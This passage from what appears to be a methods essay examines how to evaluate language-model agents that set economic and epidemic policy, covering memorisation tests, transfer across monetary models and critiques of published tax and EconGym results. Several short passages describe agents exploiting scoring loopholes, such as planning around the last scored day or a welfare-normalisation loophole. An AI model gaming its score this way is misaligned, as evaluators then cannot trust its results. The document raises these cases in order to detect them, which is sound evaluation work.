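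In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered or removed news, prices and financial indicators for ten US shares and asked five trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, for new predictions. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. They conclude that the agents mainly recited memorised patterns, which is plausible because the test period, January 2022 to June 2023, fell within GPT-4o's training data. But the percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. An agent that chooses "buy" 80 percent of the time and "sell" otherwise would give the same answer to two unrelated sets of data 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Some changes may also have been too small to justify a different decision. Running a sensible rule on the same altered data would show how many predictions should have changed.

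### What each explanation predicts

The last column of this table refers to restarting from a saved state with new random shocks.

| Explanation of the score | One reading altered | Readings shuffled | Names and news removed | Restart with new shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | decision changes sensibly | score falls | score falls only if the text was useful | lead remains |
| Forgiving economy | decision may or may not change | score changes little | score changes little | most policies still score well |
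| Luck | decision may or may not change | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | lead disappears |
| Leaked parameters | decision changes sensibly | score falls | score changes little | lead remains |
| Remembered history | decision changes little | score changes little | score falls | lead disappears |
| Loophole | exploit continues | score changes little | score changes little | lead remains |
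| Tuning to one simulator | decision changes sensibly | score falls | score changes little | lead remains |

Observation tests can barely distinguish competence from leaked parameters or tuning. An agent that copied k = 1.8 from a file still has to read inflation every period to apply it. These tests can show that a policy uses the data, but finding out where the policy came from requires leak tests and changes to the simulated economy.

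### A language model as mayor

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan published a reaction function for their epidemic mayor. In the simpler version of the mayor's city, only restrictions reduce transmission. In the other, residents' voluntary caution also multiplies it by

b = 1/(1 + 0.0005·C)

where C is the previous week's average daily cases. At 2,000 cases a day, caution alone halves transmission, and it fades as cases fall.

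The mayor's memory stores the week, the restriction and the cases on the day of each decision. The prompt includes five of these records, and each additional week of age makes a record about 10 percent less likely to be included. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested the mayor with and without a paragraph on epidemic feedback, basing each decision on either one reply or the average of ten. The paragraph explains that infections breed more infections, that immunity slows the spread, and that restrictions reduce future cases at an economic cost. In the version with cautious residents, it adds that people relax when cases fall. They ran each combination ten times. The table gives approximate total cases, with the one-reply mayor without the paragraph set at 100.

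| Mayor | Restrictions only | Restrictions and voluntary caution |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 100 | 100 |
| One reply, with explanation | 67 | 67 |
| Average of ten | 133 | slightly over 100 |
| Average of ten, with explanation | 50 | 67 |

The explanation made the mayor act earlier and more strongly in both versions of the city. This doesn't establish that the mayor understood epidemics better, because the score has no penalty for closures, and any text that encouraged strictness would have reduced cases. The result with cautious residents is more informative because the average reduction in transmission was similar in all four conditions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan therefore attribute the fall in cases to faster responses. It would help to add two controls, one with a paragraph that only advises acting early and one with the explanation written for the other version.

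Their regressions use 1,920 weekly decisions from each version. Each coefficient below is the change in the restriction level, in percentage points, for 1,000 more cases a day.

| Version and regression | Last week's cases | Average cases in the five memories |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions only, without memory | 0.2 | not included |
| Restrictions only, with memory | 6.9 | −7.6 |
| Voluntary caution, without memory | −1.3 | not included |
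| Voluntary caution, with memory | 13.6 | −15.9 |

Without the memory variables, the mayor seems to ignore cases in one city and to loosen restrictions slightly as cases rise in the other. With them, the mayor clearly tightens restrictions when last week's cases are high. But the two coefficients nearly cancel, so the mayor responds mostly to cases that are high compared with those in its memory. If cases stay high long enough to fill the memory, most of the response disappears. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call this normalisation or adaptation.

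A constant policy would have coefficients of zero, so the mayor does respond to the epidemic. But a sensible rule would respond more strongly. Early in an outbreak in the simpler city, cases fall only if restrictions exceed 62.5 percent, but a rise of 1,000 cases a day raises restrictions by just 7 points in the first week. The mayor's decisions also depend strongly on past ones. With memory included, a restriction 10 points higher last week goes with one about 5 points higher this week, even if cases are the same.

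These estimates are uncertain because recent and remembered cases tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An evaluator with saved states could separate them by keeping last week's cases fixed and changing only the five memories. The regressions also treat the explanation as a fixed addition to the restriction level (2 to 3 points for a single mayor), so they can't show whether it made the mayor more sensitive to cases. Testing that would require separate case coefficients for mayors with and without the explanation.

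### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

The mayor gives a short reason for every decision, but reading these reasons can't replace running tests. When the mayor averages ten replies, the program keeps the reason from only one of them, so the recorded reason may not match the restriction the city gets. Even a single reply can contain sound reasoning and an action that doesn't follow from it.

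Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked Gemma2 27B, a fairly small Google model, to write out a standard algorithm called UCB, calculate its values and act on them. UCB tries each button once, then picks the one with the highest score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been pressed. The model played 64 of these problems for 50 rounds each.

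In 87 percent of its rationales, the model correctly identified the button that the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm recommended. But when the rationale was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of those cases, it took the greedy action, pressing the best button among those it had already tried. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, while its introduction puts the greedy share at 64 percent.

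The failure mainly concerns exploration. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance. An economic agent with the same weakness might manage a familiar policy well but never test an unfamiliar one. Schmied and colleagues studied only models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current large models. Still, STOCKTAKE showed a related gap between diagnosis and action in newer models.

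### Good control without an explanation

People can show the reverse pattern. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had volunteers control simple simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. One was a sugar factory in which the player chose the number of workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give its equation:

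P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1)

P is output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds, both limited to values from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, output randomly rises or falls by 1,000 tons. The target is 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a success. If the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, 800 workers will produce 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. Keeping 800 workers then gives 6,000 tons again, so output can swing up and down even if the player never changes the workforce.

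Practice made Berry and Broadbent's volunteers better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Talking aloud during the task had no effect alone, but combined with instruction it improved control. Volunteers who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly.

Many psychologists took this negative correlation as evidence of separate conscious and unconscious kinds of learning. Buchner and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. A good controller stays near the target and so sees few other situations, while the questions cover the whole system. In their first experiment, with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations of output and workforce tended to spend less time on target in the second half (correlation −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37).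 A second experiment supported this explanation only in part. Students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than those with a fixed target, but answered fewer questions correctly.

If this explanation is right, a good controller's questionnaire, like a good central bank's record, doesn't cover situations that good control prevents. A fair test of an agent's knowledge would therefore cover the situations it has met separately from those it hasn't.

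### Using an agent's explanations

The bandit and sugar-factory experiments show that the quality of an agent's explanation doesn't prove whether the agent can control the economy. The sugar factory is weaker evidence about language models than about people, because a language model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches a decision. When Schmied and colleagues gave models ten buttons to choose from, the larger models tried about 65 percent of them when they reasoned in writing and 25 percent when they didn't.

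Explanations are most useful when the evaluator can test them as predictions. If the mayor writes that it closed restaurants because cases had doubled, the evaluator can restore the saved state and report that cases are steady. If the mayor closes them anyway, the doubling was not necessary for the decision. If it leaves them open, the reported rise did affect the decision, though the mayor may have misjudged how strict to be. Numerical forecasts, like the cash forecasts in CEO-Bench, are easier to check because the simulator produces the true figure a few weeks later.

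An agent's explanation can also reveal a problem that the score doesn't show. An agent that mentions the 2008 crisis in a supposedly fictional country has recognized that the country is based on a real one, and an agent that plans around the last scored day may be using a loophole. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, since an agent can act on information it never writes down.

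## Changing the parameters and the model to test transfer

An agent can respond sensibly to every inflation report and still perform well in only one economy. In the one-equation economy, an agent that learned k = 1.8 makes the same decisions as one that copied it, and the difference appears only when the economy changes. A transfer test therefore changes the simulator's parameters, equations or surface details and runs the same agent again.

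### From new seeds to a new domain

Each row of this table changes more than the row above it.

| Change | Example in the one-equation economy | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | new shocks | the agent controls this simulator, and its score wasn't luck |
| New parameter values from the same range | b = 0.6 instead of 0.5 | the agent controls the simulator at more than one exact setting |
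| Values outside the range | b = 1 | the agent adapts to unknown parameters, if it beats every fixed rule |
| Reversed or delayed effects | b = −0.5, or policy that works one period late | the agent adapts even where its usual response does harm |
| Different equations | a second equation for output, through which policy reaches inflation | the agent's skill transfers to other economic models |
| A different domain | a firm or an epidemic | the agent can manage unfamiliar systems in general |

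None of these steps shows that the agent would be useful in a real economy. One step also can't substitute for another, because an agent that runs a firm well may still misjudge an economy where policy works slowly.

The evaluator should freeze the language model, its instructions and its tools before anyone sees results from the new version, and decide separately whether the agent keeps its notes from the old economy. Keeping them tests whether the agent notices that they no longer apply, while clearing them tests whether it can learn the new economy from scratch.

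### A response that stops working

Suppose an agent always uses k = 1.8, the best response when a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and s² = 1. The evaluator then changes only b, the strength of policy. In every row, taking no action gives a loss of 5.26 and the best response gives a loss of 1.00.

| New value of b | a − 1.8b | Loss with k = 1.8 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.18 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
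| 0.8 | −0.54 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 5.26 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | no limit | −1.8 |

At b = 1, policy is twice as strong as the agent assumes, so every correction overshoots. Without new shocks, inflation that starts 2 points above target moves to 1.8 points below it, then 1.62 points above. The agent does no better than a policymaker who never acts. At b = −0.5, stimulus lowers inflation and restraint raises it, so the same 2-point gap grows to 3.6 points, then 6.48, and keeps growing without limit.

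A different agent re-estimates b from what happens after each decision. If it knows that a is still 0.9, its estimate is

b̂ = Σ u(t)·(x(t+1) − 0.9·x(t)) / Σ u(t)²

The part in brackets is the change in inflation that isn't due to persistence. Suppose b has become 1 and inflation is 2 points above target. The agent sets u = −3.6, and without a shock inflation falls to −1.8. The estimate is (−1.8 − 1.8)/(−3.6) = 1, which is correct. But a shock of ordinary size moves this first estimate by 0.28, so one period is too little evidence. After ten periods the standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to choose a response whose loss is typically within about 1 percent of the minimum.

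The next table assumes that the agent keeps k = 1.8 for ten periods and then switches to 0.9. The economy is in its usual state for b = 0.5 when b changes to 1.

| Periods scored after the change | Average loss if the agent keeps k = 1.8 | Average loss if it switches after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 20 | 4.37 | 2.33 |
| 50 | 4.90 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 5.08 | 1.27 |

A ten-period test can't distinguish the agent that learns from the one that doesn't. The learner's loss is 1.00 from period 11 on. The test has to run well past the point when a good learner could know the new value, and the evaluator should report results for the early and late periods separately.

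Separate reporting matters even more when policy is reversed. Under k = 1.8, the typical deviation reaches about 23 points after five periods and about 430 after ten. An agent that reverses its response after three periods averages 1.65 over a 100-period run, while one that takes ten periods averages almost 2,700, even though both govern perfectly from then on. The whole-run average therefore mainly measures how soon the agent noticed the reversal.

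An agent's notes from the old economy can slow its adaptation to the new one. If it pools 100 periods from the old economy with ten from the new one, it estimates b at about 0.62 and chooses k = 1.44, for a loss of 1.41. The agent calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that b is the same in both economies.

Success at b = 1 doesn't prove that the agent learned anything. The fixed response k = 1.2 has a loss of 1.10 at both b = 0.5 and b = 1, so only an agent whose loss is clearly below 1.10 at both values has adapted. Reversing the sign of b removes this doubt, because any fixed response that beats inaction at b = 0.5 does worse than inaction at b = −0.5. The fairest reversal test also renames the variables, since an agent that sees the word "inflation" has good reason to doubt that stimulus lowers it.

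A delay tests whether the agent remembers its own decisions. Suppose policy works one period late:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.5·u(t−1) + ε(t)

The response k = 1.8 now has a loss of 6.79, worse than no action, because the agent keeps correcting deviations that an earlier decision is about to remove. The best policy first forecasts next period's inflation, including the effect of the last decision, and responds to that forecast:

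u(t) = −1.8·(0.9·x(t) + 0.5·u(t−1))

Its loss is 1.81. No policy can do better, since each decision now takes effect after a shock that the policymaker couldn't foresee.

### When policy itself changes the economy

In the examples so far, the evaluator changes the economy, but a policymaker can change it too. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 when he argued that statistical relationships in past data depend on the policy of the time, an argument known as the Lucas critique.

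Suppose people expect inflation to fade quickly when the central bank responds strongly, and persistence falls as a result:

a = 0.9 − 0.4k

With b = 0.5, the best response is k = 1. Persistence is then 0.5 and the loss is 1.00. An analyst who studies this calm period and correctly measures a = 0.5 may conclude that the bank hardly needs to act, since doing nothing would give a loss of only 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. But if the bank stops responding and people notice, persistence rises to 0.9 and the loss to 5.26.

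A simulator whose households follow fixed formulas leaves out the way people change their behavior when policy changes, so an agent can exploit the formulas throughout the run. DSGE models partly address this problem, known as the Lucas critique, because their households base decisions on the policy they expect. How well they address it depends on how accurately they model those expectations.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to predict the effects of a new policy rule without choosing one complete model. In a broad family of linearised models, it is enough to estimate the effects of surprise changes in current policy and of news about future policy. In the example above, a single surprise would leave people's expectations about the bank's rule unchanged, so it wouldn't reveal that persistence rises when the bank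 stops responding, but news of future inaction would. The result is robust to the Lucas critique under McKay and Wolf's assumptions, but it requires estimates of how the economy reacts to policy news.

### Interest-rate rules in rival models

Economists have run transfer tests on interest-rate rules for decades, because they disagree about which model of the economy is right. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared rules in four models of the US economy. For each model, they calculated the best trade-off between stable inflation and stable output while limiting how much interest rates could vary.

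Levin and colleagues found that simple interest-rate rules transferred well between four models. A rule that sets the change in the interest rate, rather than its level, could be taken from any one model and come close to the best trade-off in the other three. More complicated rules could fit one model's dynamics more closely but typically did badly in the others. Similarly, an agent whose prompt gives detailed advice for one simulator may do badly in others.

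Levin, Wieland and Williams later made the test harder in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (2003). They kept the four estimated models and added a small theoretical one in which households and firms look only to the future. Their rules respond to forecasts as well as current data. The loss is the variance of inflation plus a weight λ times the variance of the output gap, the difference between output and its sustainable level.

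The next table uses λ = 1/3. Each row is a rule, and each column is an economy it is applied to. Each figure is the percentage by which the rule's loss exceeds that of the best simple rule for that economy that doesn't use forecasts. Negative figures mean that forecasts helped.

| Rule tuned to | Small theoretical model | Fuhrer-Moore | Federal Reserve staff model | Monetary Studies model | Taylor's multi-country model |
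|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small theoretical model | 0 | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Fuhrer-Moore | 831 | −1 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Federal Reserve staff model | 85 | 6 | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monetary Studies model | 81 | 27 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
| Taylor's multi-country model | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Compromise rule | 16 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 1 |

The worst failure comes from using the Fuhrer-Moore rule in the small theoretical model. In the Fuhrer-Moore model, inflation and output change slowly, so the rule can rely on a forecast of output a year ahead. The theoretical model has no such inertia. Output soon returns to normal, so a forecast for next year probably contains little information about today's problem.

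The choice of test models largely determines the conclusion. The four estimated models all describe the same country and are fitted to much the same data, and among them no transferred rule does more than 27 percent worse than the reference. An evaluator who used only those four would have concluded that rules transfer easily.

The compromise rule takes last quarter's interest rate and adds 0.4 times the amount by which forecast inflation exceeds its target and 0.4 times the current output gap. It stays within 20 percent of the reference in all five models for λ = 1/3 and λ = 1. If the central bank cares only about inflation (λ = 0), it does up to 379 percent worse. A transfer result therefore applies only to the objectives and models tested.

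In a model with forward-looking households, a poor rule can allow several paths for the economy, so that inflation and output swing only because people expect them to. A single average would hide this failure. Levin and colleagues checked ten published rules for it, most of them from work on specific models, and only two avoided it in all five models.

An agent also keeps its beliefs about the economy when it moves to a new model, and they affect its forecasts. In a further test with λ = 1, the central bank used both a rule tuned to the wrong model and forecasts from that model. When the rule from the Monetary Studies model was tested in Taylor's model, adding the wrong forecasts raised the excess loss from 3 to 32 percent. When the Fuhrer-Moore rule was tested in the Monetary Studies model, adding them lowered the excess loss from 41 to 19 percent, so two errors can partly cancel.

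All of these tests assume that the bank follows its rule forever. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that a real central bank would change course after poor results. The figures therefore describe an agent that never learns, and one that noticed its rule was failing could do better.

### How much error a model tolerates

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, chose three models that differ more deeply. Households and firms look ahead in the first, the equations in the second depend only on past values, and the third combines the two. The loss now includes the variance of changes in the interest rate. The next table shows the percentage by which the loss exceeds that of the best possible policy in each model, with equal weights on inflation and output and half that weight on interest-rate changes.

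| Rule tuned to | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4 | 48 | unstable |
| Mixed model | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| Backward-looking model | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 26 | 15 | 12 |

For scale, Levin and Williams calculate that the same loss was about 125 percent higher in the United States in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

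The rule from the forward-looking model made the backward-looking model unstable for all twelve combinations of weights tested. The rule multiplies last quarter's interest rate by about 1.5 before it responds to new data. In the forward-looking model, people anticipate these growing increases and adjust at once, so the increases rarely have to happen. In the backward-looking model, people don't look ahead, so the interest rate and the economy swing ever more widely.

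Even rules that multiply last quarter's rate by 1 are typically unstable there. These include the rules that transferred well in 1999 and the compromise rule for the five models. Success in four or five related models did not ensure that these rules would work in a model of a different type.

The rule in the last row of the table minimises the average loss over the three models. Levin and Williams then ran it in five models that had not been used to choose it. Its excess loss was 5 percent in one, 29 percent in another and about 50 percent in the remaining three. These results are worse than in the models used for tuning, but far less severe than the failures of the rules tuned to a single model.

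They explain the differences by fault tolerance, an engineering term that here means how slowly the loss rises as a rule departs from the best one. In the one-equation economy, for example, an error of 0.15 in k raises the loss by less than 1 percent when b = 0.5 and by 129 percent when b = 5. An agent whose beliefs were equally accurate in both economies would pass in the first and seem to fail in the second.

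If every model tolerates policy errors, almost any sensible rule transfers. If only one is intolerant, a good compromise rule must stay close to what that model requires. When two intolerant models require different responses, no fixed rule can do well in both, and the policymaker has to find out which economy it is in.

A policy can perform well when a model's parameters change but poorly when its equations change. *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* (Levin, Onatski and colleagues, 2005) found that a simple rule that stabilises wage growth performed almost as well as the best policy, and still performed well when parameters changed. But the features of the best policy depended heavily on how the model described wage contracts, which an evaluator who varied only the parameters would have missed.

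### Six DSGE models behind one interface

Dubey and colleagues designed a transfer test of this kind for a language model. Their six simulators share one interface and include a quarterly projection model, the widely used Smets-Wouters model, a variant for the pandemic, and a real-business-cycle model, which explains booms and recessions mainly by changes in productivity. They train a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters in one or more simulators, then test it in simulators it has not trained in.

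The interface can copy the complete state of an economy, including shocks still in progress, so the agent can act in one copy while nobody acts in another. Suppose the loss falls from 100 to 70 after the agent's decision, but falls to 60 in the no-action copy. The decision did harm, but the reward used in training would still count it as an improvement because it compares each loss with the previous one. Dubey and colleagues therefore plan to report the comparison with the no-action copy as well.

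They also plan to use historical pandemic scenarios and surprises in European monetary policy only once, after choosing the model and reward. They hypothesize that training in several simulators makes the agent more reliable in an unfamiliar one, though it can't correct errors that all the simulators share. As of 1 October 2026, the transfer results were still placeholders too, so the study provides no evidence yet that a language model's policy skill transfers.

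Its measured results concern the score. Without a language model, the researchers applied hand-picked actions in three simulated crises. Besides the recession, where rate cuts raised the loss, they tried rate rises in two others:

| Crisis and action | Size of action | Weights in the score | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagflation, rate rise | 0.05 | more on inflation | 334 | 333 |
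| Stagflation, rate rise | 0.50 | standard | 369 | 378 |
| Cost-push shock, rate rise | 0.25 | standard | 2,664 | 2,996 |

A cost-push shock raises firms' costs and therefore prices. Raising rates is a plausible response, but it made the score 12 percent worse. Dubey and colleagues again point to the score's short horizon. They also say the result under stagflation depends on the weights. But their two stagflation rows differ in both the weights and the size of the action, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the sign.

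This kind of score can train an agent to do nothing. The reward subtracts a penalty for large actions, so an intervention lowers the score immediately, while its benefit may come only after scoring ends. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine", in which doing little is safer than trying a policy with a delayed benefit. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries, so the model may never discover the useful intervention. They plan to add example runs from simple rules and to vary the horizon from one quarter to twelve.

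An agent that does nothing can also appear to transfer successfully if the new simulator recovers on its own. Comparing its results with the copied no-action paths would reveal this, because the two would match.

In all six models, each of the agent's decisions is added to the existing policy as a temporary shock that fades over a fixed period. The simulated public may therefore treat the decisions as a series of surprises and never learn that a new policymaker is in charge. If so, good results in all six models would be weak evidence of how people respond once they know the agent's rule.

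### Related experiments with language models

There may not yet be a completed experiment in which a language model learns to make policy in one economic simulator and then makes policy in another. The eleven-model test by Hinterlang and Taenzer has a similar design, but their central-bank controller wasn't a language model.

*Shachi* (2025), which describes a framework for simulations with many language-model agents, includes a memory-transfer experiment. A hundred agents played households in the EconAgent economy for 240 months. The researchers then gave their memories to agents taking a psychological test of 30 cognitive biases. The experiment shows how to transfer experience from an economic simulation to another setting, but it doesn't measure whether policy skill transfers, because agents made no economic policy in either setting.

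Besides their three learning tasks, Fish and colleagues measured how models choose between conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality when assigning work. Models that favoured equality in this task also showed more bias towards the US Democratic party in two separate evaluations. A tendency can therefore extend from one setting to another, which matters for an agent that will set taxes, but this doesn't show that skill transfers too.

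An evaluator could use their learning tasks for the first steps of a transfer test with little work, because a program generates each version. The evaluator can draw new hidden values, including values outside the original range, without writing new questions. Changing the equations is harder, because someone has to build a second economy and calculate what good policy looks like there.

### The objection that mastering one economy is competence

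One could defend single-simulator scores by arguing that competence consists of mastering regularities. A central banker sets policy for one country, and nobody calls her incompetent just because her habits would fail in an economy where stimulus lowers inflation. On this view, a transfer test penalizes an agent for learning its job.

The objection is correct if the claim is only that an agent controls a particular simulator. Controlling a simulator means using its regularities, so failure elsewhere doesn't weaken that claim. A company that wants to manage one warehouse, and has a simulator that closely matches it, may need only an agent that controls that simulator.

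The objection fails for the claim that the agent's skill transfers to other models, because there the regularities themselves are in dispute. The Fuhrer-Moore rule was almost ideal in one account of the US economy and had a loss more than nine times the reference in another. A central bank doesn't know which model is right, so it can't choose a rule by how well it performs in its own model. Levin and Williams credit the economist Patrick Minford with a practical illustration, a policy committee whose members each believe in a different model. A robust rule is one that all of them can accept, although none considers it ideal.

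An agent's mastery of a simulator supports the claim that it adapted to unknown parameters if it can repeat that mastery when the parameters change. An agent that found k = 1.8 when b was 0.5 and then finds k = 0.9 when b is 1 has exploited regularities in both economies, and its method of finding them transferred from the first to the second.

### Why a failed transfer is hard to interpret

An agent may fail in a new simulator for reasons other than poor judgement. The run may be too short, or small errors may do more damage in the new economy. A change in the interface can also cause failure. If the old simulator measured policy in percentage points and the new one uses hundredths of a point, an agent that overlooks the change will act at a hundredth of the intended strength. In the one-equation economy, its loss would be 4.85, almost the same as if it had done nothing. This mistake would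 be serious in practice, but it is an error in reading units rather than in economic judgement.

The models that Dubey and colleagues connected also give the agent different tasks. In the Smets-Wouters model, it stabilises inflation and output with monetary and fiscal policy. In the real-business-cycle model, it has targets for output and consumption, and one of its levers is called an output stabiliser. An agent that trained in the first model and fails in the second may have misunderstood the lever, or it may have learned about inflation but had no use for that knowledge in the second model.

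Raw losses are also hard to compare across models because some economies are more volatile than others. Levin and Williams chose a rule to minimise the largest loss across their three models. With the same weights as in the table above, the mixed model's high volatility largely determined the choice, and in the backward-looking model the rule did 89 percent worse than the best policy. The rule that minimised the average loss did only 12 percent worse there. An evaluator should calculate the skill score separately for each simulator, with its own floor and reference, before comparing results.

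Two more sets of runs help locate the cause of a failure. In the first, a fresh copy of the language model starts in the new simulator without notes or training from the old one. If the fresh copy has a skill of 0.6 and the experienced agent has 0.1, the experienced agent was misled by what it learned in the old simulator. If both score 0.1, transfer isn't the main problem. In the second set, a numerical controller learns from the same observations over the same number of periods. If it also scores near 0.1, the test probably didn't allow enough time or information, and the evaluator should lengthen the run before judging the agent.

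## Applying the checks to published macroeconomic and public-policy results

Readers of a published result usually can't rerun the simulator, but they can ask what the researchers claimed, what the agent saw, which floor policies and seeds the researchers used, and what they changed. The answers often support a narrower claim than the one in the summary. The five results below concern taxes, pensions, interest rates, household decisions and an epidemic.

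### A tax planner and its optimal benchmark

In their summary, Karten and colleagues claim that their language-model planner improves social welfare relative to Saez taxes. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar earned, at any income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. The number a describes the shape of the income distribution. With G = 0.2, a = 2 and e = 0.5, the best rate is 0.8/1.8 = 44 percent. If people respond twice as strongly (e = 1), the best rate falls to 0.8/2.8 = 29 percent.

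The detailed results contradict the summary. In the simulation with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the 2024 US federal schedule, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three brackets.

Karten and colleagues built the Saez schedules from the planner's schedules. In the seven-bracket case they couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they varied the planner's final rates along a grid and kept the best result. Because the search started from the planner's rates, the benchmark's win shows that a mechanical search could improve the planner's schedule by about 10 percent, but not that Saez's formula alone beats a language model. Karten and colleagues argue that the Saez method could not have found its solution without the planner's schedule. Starting the same grid search from the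 US schedule would test this.

The planner works partly like a search procedure. Its prompt includes the best schedule so far and instructions to try different rates and then settle on the best. With both instructions, it reached 84.9 percent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 77.9 percent without the instruction to explore and 63.0 percent without the instruction to settle. A natural floor policy would change the rates at random and keep the best schedule found, but Karten and colleagues use only the US and Saez schedules as baselines. They do not report the number of seeds or any intervals for the welfare gains.

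The gain of 93 percent depends heavily on whether the simulated workers are satisfied with their taxes. In the seven-bracket version, each worker has a short biography and judges whether its taxes are acceptable, and a dissatisfied worker loses about half its utility. One entrepreneur earning about $180,000 was satisfied because it kept 68 percent of its next dollar, above its target of 65 percent, and paid 22 percent of its income in tax, below its limit of 25 percent. If every worker were dissatisfied under the US schedule and satisfied under the planner's, welfare would double even if nobody worked or consumed any differently, so these judgements alone could produce the whole gain.

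The planner and the workers run on the same Llama model, so the planner may succeed because the model makes the same judgment of a fair rate in both roles. Running the workers on a different model would test this. Larger models came closer to the best attainable welfare (98.2 percent for GPT-4o and 90.0 percent for Llama), but Karten and colleagues describe this as replacing the model used in the simulation. If the workers' model changed too, the improvement may not be due to the planner.

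Dividing utility by current pre-tax income also creates a possible loophole. A worker who earns 100 and has a utility of 10 adds 0.100 to the welfare score. If higher taxes cut that worker's pre-tax income to 80 and utility to 9, the contribution rises to 0.113, although the worker is worse off. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the published run, so the planner probably made little use of the loophole.

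The evidence supports the claim that the planner found a tax schedule that suited these simulated workers better than the US one, but not the claim that the planner beats optimal taxes.

### Crediting one part of a simulated government

Mi and colleagues conclude from their EconGym results that combinations of AI and economic rules consistently do best. One of their main examples is the economy that lasted 78 years with a language model running only the central bank. With language models in all three roles, the economy lasted 7 years. The Saez tax or the trained pension controller, rather than the language model, may explain the longer run.

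To measure the language model's contribution, one has to change a single role and leave the other two alone. The full results contain one such comparison for each role:

| Role that changes | Other two roles | Years with a rule | Years with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | trained pension controller, Taylor rule | 82 (Saez tax) | 9 |
| Pensions | Saez tax, Taylor rule | 84 (IMF rule) | 60 |
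| Central bank | Saez tax, trained pension controller | 82 (Taylor rule) | 78 |

Mi and colleagues take the IMF rule, a formula for adjusting pensions, from the International Monetary Fund. In all three comparisons, the economy lasted longer with the rule. The language model did the least harm at the central bank and the most when it set taxes, which probably explains much of the early collapse when it held all three roles.

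The economies can be compared on GDP and inequality as well as the number of years. The economy with a language model at the central bank had the highest GDP of all 33 combinations, nearly three times the GDP under the Taylor rule. Its Gini coefficient was also much lower, at 0.32 rather than 0.51. Mi and colleagues emphasise these results, which could mean that the four lost years were a trade-off for a richer and more equal society.

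The labour figures suggest another explanation. Average labour was 1,355 with the language model and 606 with the Taylor rule. An interest rate is unlikely to more than double the amount people work, but a pension authority that sets the retirement age might. Of the nine combinations that use the same kind of trained pension controller, four have average labour between 606 and 699, and the other five have between 1,316 and 1,390. Training seems to have produced one of two very different pension policies in each combination, and the economy with the language model may have had the more productive one. Freezing one trained pension controller and running it with each central bank on the same seeds would show whether this explains the difference.

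Other entries show how uncertain small differences are:

- Two entries have the same type of trained controller in all three roles, yet one economy lasted 5 years and the other 54.
- Two entries agree in every column although a trained controller runs the central bank in one and the Taylor rule runs it in the other. Either the central bank had no effect in those runs or someone copied a row by mistake.
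- Mi and colleagues write that combining the Saez tax with the Taylor rule extends the life of the economy, and that adding the IMF rule gives the weakest overall performance. Their table gives 68 years for the Saez tax alone, 73 for the Taylor rule alone, 54 for the two together and 84 for all three.

A difference of four years therefore means little. The fall from 82 years to 9 is much larger, but it also compares only one entry with another. In addition, the households copy behaviour from a 2022 survey of US families, so they may react unrealistically to policies unlike those of 2022.

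The results support the claim that language models failed in all three roles in this economy. They provide no evidence that a language model improves a government that already follows good rules.

### What language adds to a learning algorithm

Ma, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Speak, Decide*, report larger gains from language. They use TaxAI, the simulator in which Sharma compared tax controllers. Its households differ in earning ability and decide how much to save and how long to work. The government taxes income and wealth and decides what share of output to spend. A run lasts up to 300 years but ends early if the economy collapses.

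LAMP controls the households, not the government, so its score does not directly measure policymaking. A language model writes news about the economy and advice for each household, and the households exchange short public statements. The system converts these texts into numbers and passes them to a controller trained by trial and error, which makes the decisions.

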